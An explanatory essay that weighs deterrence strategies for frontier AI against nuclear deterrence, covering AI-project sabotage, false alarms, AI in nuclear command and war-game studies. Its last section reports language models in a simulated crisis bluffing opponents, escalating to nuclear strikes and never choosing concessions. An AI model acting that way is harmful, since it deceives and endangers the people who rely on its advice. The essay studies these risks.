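A nuclear warhead that reaches a city destroys it, and no country can be confident of intercepting a large attack. Sabotaging an AI project is much less certain to work. If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to the last good copy of the model. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects,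 and both projects continued, but more slowly. MIRI concedes that this is a limited sample. The result also depends on how much damage the exercises' designers assumed sabotage would do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chain for the best AI chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A country could protect its data centres, but that would take time and money it needed for the race. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to leave the data centres exposed, and to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They compare this exposure with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

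Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence, since it would make racing slower and more expensive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects deterrence to slow progress but not halt it permanently. This is a weaker claim than the original one, that nobody would dare to try. A delay still helps a country that is behind, because it can use the time to catch up. But if both sides sabotage each other equally, the leader stays ahead and each has a new grievance against the other.

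### Carrying out the threat

To deter, a threat must be credible as well as severe. Under MAD, a country threatens to retaliate after it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, because of something its rival might do later. Wildeford and Delaney think this would make the saboteur easy to deter. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review implied that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of such a response.

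Existing norms also protect data centres. Governments treat training a model as legitimate business and would regard a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to adapt to strategic realities, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

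For that to happen, governments would have to accept that one country may attack another's civilian industry before the other has attacked anyone. Countries without frontier AI would have good reason to fear that precedent, since a powerful neighbour could use the same argument to justify attacking their laboratories or power stations.

Delaney estimates a 60% chance that China, if it expected to lose its power, would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. He finds the strategic logic strong but thinks leaders and institutions might struggle to take the first step.

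### Where the line is

A bid for superintelligence has no starting event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the "intelligence recursion", the point when a huge number of AIs are designing the next generation without human help.

MIRI objects that companies could approach this line through "salami slicing", taking many small steps that each seem too minor to justify an attack. They could do this unintentionally, since a model that gets better at programming also becomes more useful for developing AI. If AI systems that develop better AI then produced superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals would notice the breach too late to respond.

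Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the process at months to years, and that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft that stray into NATO airspace. NATO countries haven't said exactly when they would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

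In both examples, the forbidden act is unusual, and a country can easily stay well away from it. But AI companies move closer to a forbidden act whenever they improve their products. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or at the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Governments would then have to accept a delay in some of the benefits of advanced AI before they had seen any danger.

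### Keeping the fighting limited

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) works partly because nobody trusts a nuclear war to stay small. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, needs governments to expect that a cyberattack on a data centre would stay contained, because few governments would believe a threat to launch an attack that seemed likely to end in nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the ladder to help, because early and mild sabotage would show a rival how strongly the other side objects and leave time to negotiate. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but within six months of their essay the United States was at war with Iran. Sabotage may not have caused the war, but the case gives little reason to think such campaigns stay contained.

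*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Delaney writes that such a war could lead to sabotage, since attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were already fighting. Better security could also increase the danger. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, governments could only threaten them with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

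The victim's response matters as much as the attacker's restraint. Delaney estimates about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He thinks that most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, but that leaders might still refuse to back down for fear of looking weak.

### Putting numbers on the threat

In its simplest form, a threat deters only if

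chance of detection × chance of acting × loss > gain.

Suppose a government expects to gain 60 from a bid for superintelligence and to lose 100 if its rival attacks. These numbers and those below are illustrative.

| Chance that the rival detects the bid | Chance that it then acts | Expected loss | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81 | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 64 | Just |
| 75% | 75% | 56 | No |
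| 70% | 70% | 49 | No |

The threat fails in the last two rows even though detection and action are both likely. A government that puts each at 75% estimates only a 56% chance of an attack, because an attack requires both.

A harsher threat can deter less. Missile strikes might double the loss to 200, but if fear of war cut the chance of acting from 90% to 40%, the expected loss in the first row would fall from 81 to 72.

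The simple formula assumes that the bidder keeps its gain even if the rival attacks, which would be true only if sabotage failed to stop the project. If sabotage always works, the bidder gains only when the rival doesn't attack. The bid is then worth (1 − r)G − rL on average, where r is the chance that the rival both detects the bid and acts on it, G is the gain and L is the loss. The threat therefore deters when r is greater than G/(G + L). With a gain of 60 and a loss of 100, r has to exceed only 37.5%, and the threat would deter in every row of the table.

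That is more favourable to MAIM, but it depends on the attack leaving the bidder much worse off than if it had never tried. Rehman and colleagues doubt this, because a government that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If the only extra loss is wasted investment, say 10, r has to exceed 60/70, or about 86%. Even the 81% in the first row would no longer be enough to deter. A government that expects its rival to get there first would also count avoiding domination as part of the gain, which raises the required r further.

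Delaney multiplies his three estimates, 70%, 60% and 60%, and gets about a 25% chance that these threats and attacks will slow AI by at least six months. He therefore finds a delay that long unlikely, even though he considers each of the three steps more likely than not. The estimates are his own judgement, and others could reasonably choose quite different ones.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

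V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of attacking. Take I = 10 and D = 1,000. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 122. If it has a 10% chance, the prize has to be worth 9,100. Hidden submarines deter by keeping π low.

The paper argues that no comparable deterrent restrains a race to artificial general intelligence. The loser would be too weak to retaliate, and holding back would not keep a country safe, because it would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI. This assumes that the winner dominates completely. If the loser's submarines could still fire, the winner would have to fear retaliation.

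### Alternatives to sabotage

RAND researchers have looked for ways to make an AI race less dangerous without threats of sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it. Good defences would reduce what a rival could gain from a bid to win the race, because coming second would no longer be fatal. But if China also protected its industry, the United States would find it harder to stop a Chinese bid. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

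Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational option in which the United States would protect its data centres, conceal its progress and commit to massive retaliation against sabotage. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, contend that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. That is true if the competition resembles a stag hunt and each side trusts the other enough. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, worries that the advantage from breaking an agreement could be tremendous. He proposes that governments publicly agree in advance to punish any country that cheats by more than it gained. This would increase the loss in the formula, but a country that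 had won a decisive lead would be very hard to punish. Manheim partly addresses this by suggesting that the agreement would also include instructions for a future superintelligence to remedy the breach, which would help only if the superintelligence respected an agreement that its own makers had broken.

### How frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons

Several of these disagreements come from the differences between a bomb and a general-purpose technology.

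| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Consequence for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having and using | A country can keep a warhead for decades without firing it | A model can start work on weapons or on its successor as soon as it exists | Rivals may feel they have to act during development |
| Civilian value | Warheads have none | The same models and data centres serve ordinary customers | Restraint costs more, and an attack harms more bystanders |
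| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | A government may not fully control the project it has to answer for |
| Copying and theft | Thieves would need scarce nuclear material as well as designs | Thieves can copy a model's weights as a file, though running it takes hardware | Leads may not last, and destroying a building may not destroy the model |
| Pace of change | New weapons usually take years | New models appear within months | Red lines go out of date |
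| Knowledge of the cost | Hiroshima and Nagasaki made it plain | No comparable event has happened | Leaders may misjudge the danger, or each other's view of it |

Private ownership may be the least lasting of these differences. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* says that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and that the company then had to disable both. A government can evidently intervene when it wants to, but that order restricted who could use finished models, whereas MAIM would require a government to stop a company from developing one.

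The lack of an AI equivalent of Hiroshima is harder to remedy. Deterrence is most reliable when all sides know how destructive a war would be and know that the others know it too. American and Soviet leaders had seen what one atomic bomb did to a city, and each could assume that the other had too. A leader who fears losing control of a superintelligence can't be sure that a foreign counterpart shares the fear, or believes in superintelligence at all. A sincere, desperate threat from Beijing might look like a bluff to Washington. Wildeford and Delaney list this lack of mutual understanding among the main reasons why MAIM differs from MAD.

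### What the nuclear analogy can still teach

Hendrycks and Khoja say that they compare MAIM with MAD only to explain MAIM, and that their argument rests on the features of AI itself. They also object to critics who test MAIM against the textbook conditions for MAD, because MAD has survived even though reality never quite met those conditions.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth applies two Cold War images to AI. The first is from Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In 1953 he compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Kluth thinks this may be too optimistic for AI, because the superpowers had time to settle into a stable stand-off. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline.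 Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match on purpose, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely.

Persuasion's essay, which calls for a ban on superintelligence, rejects the analogy at a more basic level, because people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. If so, the first country to build one might gain nothing. Leaders who believed this would need little deterring, but President Trump's refusal to slow down suggests that he doesn't believe it.

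The analogy between MAIM and MAD is most misleading about vulnerability. During the Cold War, MAD left cities exposed but protected the weapons. A submarine captain who knew that the enemy couldn't find him had no need to fire early. MAIM exposes the AI project, which is both the prize and the possible weapon. If a rival could destroy a data centre at any moment, its owners would have a reason to finish their work before an attack. On this point the Cold War supports Frelinger and Mueller's case for resilience better than it supports MAIM, although a resilient project is also harder to stop if its owner tries for a monopoly.

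## Critics of deterrence on speed, error and AI in nuclear command

Hidden submarines are one reason many strategists trust nuclear deterrence more than threats to sabotage a rival's AI project. Critics think nuclear deterrence doesn't deserve this trust. They argue that the organisations that control the weapons fail in ways their leaders don't foresee, that luck explains part of the peace since 1945, and that threatening mass killing is wrong even if it works. AI in nuclear command could make some of these problems worse and might ease others.

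### Organisations that fail

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that governments start wars because they misjudge how the wars will end. Britain and France entered the Crimean War wrongly expecting an easy victory, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 on a plan that depended on a series of unlikely events. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make the important prediction easy, because a leader doesn't need to know whether a war would destroy two cities or ten to see that it isn't worth fighting. Even bad estimates therefore lead to caution. He concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would probably make war less likely.

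Scott Sagan's chapter in a later book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, sets out three conditions for deterrence to work. Countries must not attack a rival that is still building its first bombs, each side's weapons must be able to survive a first strike, and nobody may set one off by accident or without authority. Waltz expects governments to meet these conditions because doing so is so obviously in their interest. Sagan replies that the military organisations handling the weapons follow routines, settle for the first acceptable plan and pursue their own narrow goals. Officers are also more inclined than civilians to attack a growing rival now rather than face it later. He takes most of his evidence from the United States, where civilian control is strong, because he expects any problems found there to be worse elsewhere.

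In *Limits of safety*, Sagan explains why adding safeguards may not help. Nuclear organisations are so complex that backup devices can introduce hidden faults, and so tightly connected that one failure quickly causes others. Their members also have interests to protect, which limits what they learn from accidents. Sagan found many close calls in formerly classified American archives.

One case involved a backup for a warning system. In the 1960s, a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs regularly circled near the American warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack or a broken link had caused it. In January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the station, the resulting silence would have looked like an attack, which was the false alarm the crew was there to prevent.

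Another incident shows how one failure can lead to the next. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

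The organisations were also slow to learn. Three days after the Duluth alarm, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida because someone was running a test tape. In November 1979 a training tape in an American warning computer produced another false warning of an attack.

Defenders have two answers. The first is that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, do dangerous work with remarkably few disasters. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's summary of the theory behind this answer, that a well-designed organisation can compensate for the failings of the people in it. The second, which follows from Waltz's reasoning, is that an accident isn't a war, and a leader who knows that war means ruin will look for reasons not to respond.

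Sagan's cases show that serious accidents happen even in a rich country with professional forces, but not how close any of them came to starting a war, because someone stopped each one early. Waltz's theory, however, is about leaders' decisions, and no leader made a decision in the bear incident. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time.

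### How much was luck?

Sagan compares the Cold War to a walk across thin ice, and argues that two countries getting across once is a poor reason for others to follow them. Waltz finds it odd that people who look back on a happy nuclear past expect things to go badly from now on.

The 81 years without nuclear war since Nagasaki are limited evidence about how high the risk is. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through that period without a nuclear war was 92% at an annual risk of 0.1%, 44% at 1%, and 8% at 3%. The record is therefore some evidence against a risk as high as 3%, but it barely helps to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. The difference matters because at 1% a year, a nuclear war in the next 81 years is more likely than not.

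Defenders can object that it isn't "luck" when an officer checks before acting, since armed forces put officers in such posts to check. Critics answer that no plan called for a car on the runway. Both sides cite the 1983 false alarm in a Soviet bunker.

### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, a secret centre south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A display indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and the computer gave this information its highest reliability rating. Over the next few minutes it reported four more launches. The officer in charge was Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and engineer.

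The alarm came at a bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and NATO was about to station new missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

Petrov doubted the alarm for several reasons. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he thought it was unreliable. His staff couldn't see a missile in the satellite images, and the ground radars hadn't confirmed one, although missiles would have come within their range only later. He told his superiors by telephone that the alarm was false. He later put the odds that he was right at about fifty-fifty, and he found out only when no missiles arrived. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flame of a rocket. Petrov received a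 reprimand for failing to keep his log during the alarm, and the public didn't hear about the incident until the 1990s.

People disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that he decided not to report the warning, and that reporting it could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate immediately. Petrov said in interviews that he did call his superiors, but told them not to believe the computer. When he received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations objected that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to launch required confirmation from several systems, including ground radars. Russia had an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, and the radars would have shown nothing. But Soviet leaders were old, ill and afraid of a surprise attack, and nobody knows how long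 they would have waited. Much of the detail also comes from what Petrov remembered many years later.

The evidence does not fully support calling Petrov "the man who saved the world", because the chain in which he caught the error had other checks further up. Defenders of deterrence can fairly say that catching it was his job. But Petrov gave the critics some support when he said that his colleagues were soldiers trained to obey, and that another officer on duty that night might have reported an attack.

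### Why an accurate system gives mostly false alarms

Petrov was right to be sceptical even of a computer that reported the highest reliability. Consider a hypothetical warning system that decides once a day whether an attack is under way and is right 99.9% of the time, both on days with an attack and on days without one. If a real attack comes once a century, the system will almost certainly catch it. But over the century's roughly 36,500 days, it will also misjudge one peaceful day in a thousand, which makes about 36 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore less than 3%.

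| Warning system | False alarms in a century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One system, 99.9% accurate | 36 | 3% |
| One system, 99.99% accurate | 4 | 21% |
| Two 99.9% systems that must agree and whose errors are unrelated | 0.04 | 96% |
| The same two systems, if one error in ten affects both | 4 | 21% |

Adding a second system helps far more than improving the first tenfold, but only if the same fault can't mislead both. For example, sunlight on clouds can fool a satellite's camera but not a radar, while a training tape in a central computer can imitate every sensor at once. The last row quantifies Sagan's point about hidden faults in backups.

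An officer's prior beliefs also matter. If he thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack today, an alarm from the first system should make him 91% sure that one is under way. But if the true chance is still one in 36,500, the alarm is almost certainly false. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and its users fed it mainly evidence that confirmed their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz say this bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

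A false alarm needn't lead to war, however. A government whose weapons can survive an attack can wait and see whether bombs fall. The danger comes mainly from launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that eliminating missiles in silos would remove the need to launch them on warning. Sagan, in *On the Brink*, adds that no nuclear policy requires the United States to keep more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. The risk of false alarms is therefore a reason to avoid haste and vulnerable missiles, but not necessarily to abandon deterrence.

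### What AI could make worse

AI could leave leaders less time to respond to an attack without ever controlling a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and that hypersonic glide weapons could cut this to less than ten. These weapons aren't much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they use AI-enabled navigation to steer around sensors, so defenders detect them later. Satellites can still see the rocket that launches one, so the first alarm may come as early as before, but there would be less of the time Petrov needed to confirm whether an attack was real. A speaker at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

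Automation bias could weaken the human check. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical system that handles every step from satellite data to a confident recommendation for the president. The country would still keep its pledge of human control over launch, but the president would have no other information to judge the recommendation by. Petrov also knew something about how his system could go wrong. Users of a machine-learning model know less about how it might fail, because even its developers often can't trace how it reached a conclusion.

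AI might also narrow the choices that leaders consider. The American president has a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. In an essay for the Federation, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) imagines putting it on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then having software predict what the president wants to know, and finally having it recommend courses of action. Long thinks each step probably adds risk, even though each sounds reasonable. A president with six minutes is unlikely to look for an option that isn't on the screen. AI Frontiers points out that many of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in the first days, and advisers had time to discard them. Software could instead give leaders more choices if its designers made it list reasons to wait, though simulated crises suggest that language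 models have dangerous tendencies too.

If AI makes submarines easier to find, as Kimball fears, the pressure to launch early will no longer apply mainly to silos.

Hacking is another danger. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran for officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some teams could break into their opponent's nuclear command network, and many did. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. An AI warning system would add another vulnerability, because hackers might be able to fool it with misleading data without taking control of it.

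### What AI could improve

Long thinks AI would probably add only a modest risk of false alarms, because American warning systems are already semi-automated. AI could combine their data with records of earlier launches and with intelligence on the enemy's readiness and submarine patrols. Petrov did something similar when he asked whether five missiles made sense as a first strike. If software reached a sound assessment in one minute instead of five, leaders would have four more minutes to think. AI could also search a country's own command network for weaknesses before an enemy found them.

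The main obstacle is that engineers can train software on decades of missile tests, but nobody has data from a nuclear attack between major powers. The software may therefore learn to recognise a launch very well without learning to tell an attack from a test or an accident.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains everything a real attack would show. But that depends on where the AI gets its data. In 1979, officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that the stations had detected nothing. Software connected to those stations could have made the same comparison, but software that relied on the central computer would have treated the tape as real. The figures in the table also suggest that AI would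 be safer as a separate check on an alarm than as a single program that merges every source into one assessment.

AI Frontiers argues that the fear of machines launching nuclear weapons distracts from what people will do. It says no politician would give up the most important decision of their life, and authoritarian leaders would be even less willing. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals found none about nuclear decisions. Armed forces want AI to find thousands of moving targets, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. On this view, the danger is that people will start a war because AI has fueled arms races, spread deception and rushed their decisions.

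This is convincing about ordinary launch decisions, but governments have come closer to delegation than it implies. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Long thinks the Soviet leaders wanted such a system because they had no clear line of succession and didn't trust their generals enough to delegate the decision in advance. Other governments could have the same problem. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an AI version.

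Perimeter may have had a calming effect, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to act on a doubtful alarm. But a system that retaliates after an explosion is very different from one that fires on a warning.

### Is it wrong to threaten mass killing?

Some critics would object to deterrence even if it never failed. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared it to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the front bumpers of cars. Everyone would drive carefully and perhaps no baby would be hurt, but it would still be wrong to use babies this way.

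One moral argument against nuclear deterrence holds that deliberately killing a city's population is wrong, and that people shouldn't intend to do wrong, even on a condition they hope will never be met. Deterrence seems to require such an intention. Even if a president is privately bluffing, thousands of officers must be ready to obey the order. If these claims are right, the threat is wrong whether or not it keeps the peace.

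Some defenders reject the claim about intentions. In 1978 the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, if forming it prevents disaster. Others warn that abolishing nuclear weapons could lead to major war. The National Interest's *A TNI Classic* quotes Waltz's warning that abolition would "make the world safe for the fighting of World War III". Sagan, in *Sagan Responds*, says Waltz exaggerates how much peace the weapons have produced.

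Sagan's reply matters to anyone who justifies the threat by its results, because the justification fails if the results are poor. It wouldn't matter to Ramsey, whose objection doesn't depend on results. Kavka's defence also has a practical problem, because a decent leader may be unable to sincerely intend retaliation, knowing that it would kill millions and save nobody. An opponent who guesses this has less to fear. One solution is a machine that would carry out the threat even if the leader wouldn't.

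### Are automated threats more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz start from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain.

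They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Everyone first read a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order. Each member of the public read one of these two versions, and MPs read both.

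In the first survey, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit nuclear threat, while support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Automating that threat raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, and 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% when Putin kept control. The second survey left out a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat remained more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically clear.

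The MPs were harder to impress.

| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance Russia uses one by mistake | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs didn't find the automated threat significantly more believable than the one under Putin's control, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less certain about how a computer would behave, or thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from one. The results offer some support for the idea that automation makes threats more effective, but mixed support for the idea that it makes them more believable. The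 scenario also presents the most favorable case for automation, because intelligence agencies vouch for the system. In reality, a leader would struggle to prove that nobody could switch it off. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have done much to deter the Americans.

A threat that deters better can still make nuclear war more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a person controls the launch, the opponent crosses the line 50% of the time and the person responds by firing 20% of the time, so the risk of nuclear use is 10%. If a machine controls the launch, the opponent crosses the line only 20% of the time, but the machine responds by firing 95% of the time. The risk is then 19%, or about 21% if the machine also has a 2% chance of firing by mistake when the opponent has not crossed the line. To bring the risk back to 10%, the machine would have to cut the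 chance of a crossing from 50% to below 9%. Nothing in the MPs' answers suggests an effect of that size.

Automating nuclear launch makes the threat credible because the machine can't reconsider, but it also removes the human judgment that let Petrov recognize a false alarm. In the first survey, the public put the chance of mistaken nuclear use about 13 points higher under automation. The MPs saw no clear difference. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, but they worry that some leaders will find it tempting.

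### What carries over to AI outside nuclear command

Sagan's criticism of organisations applies almost unchanged to AI, because it concerns people, routines and connected machines. Faulty flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda attributes the Cuban missile crisis to misperception, poor communication and faulty organisations more than to nuclear weapons themselves. He concludes that well-designed AI models won't be enough if the organisations using them are careless. The base-rate problem also applies to an intelligence agency watching for a rival's secret bid for superintelligence. Such bids would be very rare, so most of the agency's alarms would probably be false, which is a serious problem for any policy of sabotage.

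The argument about luck depends much more on nuclear destructiveness. In 2010 automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes, but the market recovered. When failures are frequent and survivable, people can count them and improve the system instead of guessing the risk from a clean record. The argument would apply in full to an AI system that people could never bring back under control. Ramsey's objection is to threatening innocent people with death, so it has little force against a threat to disable a data centre, unless that threat relies on the fear of nuclear war.

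Waltz's defence of deterrence also depends on how destructive nuclear weapons are. He pointed out that HMS *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, whereas a better missile doesn't make the other side's missiles useless. AI Frontiers estimates that China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against the American 3,700, and doubts that any leader would feel safe with so small a share of a rival's AI capability. An army that automates conventional war therefore takes on the failures that Sagan described without the certainty of ruin that was supposed to make its leaders careful.

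Conventional and nuclear systems also overlap. Kimball gives the example of a cyberattack on a network they share, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* identifies the same danger in giving an AI authority to attack satellites that serve both kinds of forces.

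## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Language models learn from human writing, which presumably includes both survivors' accounts of Hiroshima and decades of strategic theory in which a small nuclear strike is one option among many. They may or may not have absorbed people's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Researchers test how models behave by having them play national leaders or their advisers in invented crises. A model "chooses" war only in the sense that its output names that option. The results still matter, because armed forces already use language models for planning, and automation bias could lead officers to accept a model's recommendations.

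Concern about language models escalating crises began with two experiments from 2024. In one, by Rivera and colleagues, five models each ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five escalated early and unpredictably, sometimes as far as a nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common, and that violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers in most of the models. In the other experiment, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game about a US–China crisis, without nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' answers could be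 more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. The main studies of 2026 have no human players for comparison, which makes their results harder to judge.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another and against themselves, for a total of 329 turns. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

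Every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would actually do (the action), so it could bluff. Both sides moved simultaneously, then saw each other's choices. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even just an announcement, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps higher on this scale. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

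In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, and in 76% at least one side threatened the other's cities. The 95% figure may slightly overstate actual nuclear use, because a threat against cities ranks above a tactical strike on Payne's escalation ladder, and he mentions three such threats that came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

| Share of its games in which a model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
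|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row covers only three cases. Gemini deliberately launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been briefed that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached the same level of escalation by accident in two games, after choosing a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

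Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, including a symbolic gesture of restraint and a proposal for a ceasefire, but no model ever chose one. The mildest action they chose was returning their forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. When they de-escalated, they only fought less hard, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev each conceded something to end the Cuban missile crisis.

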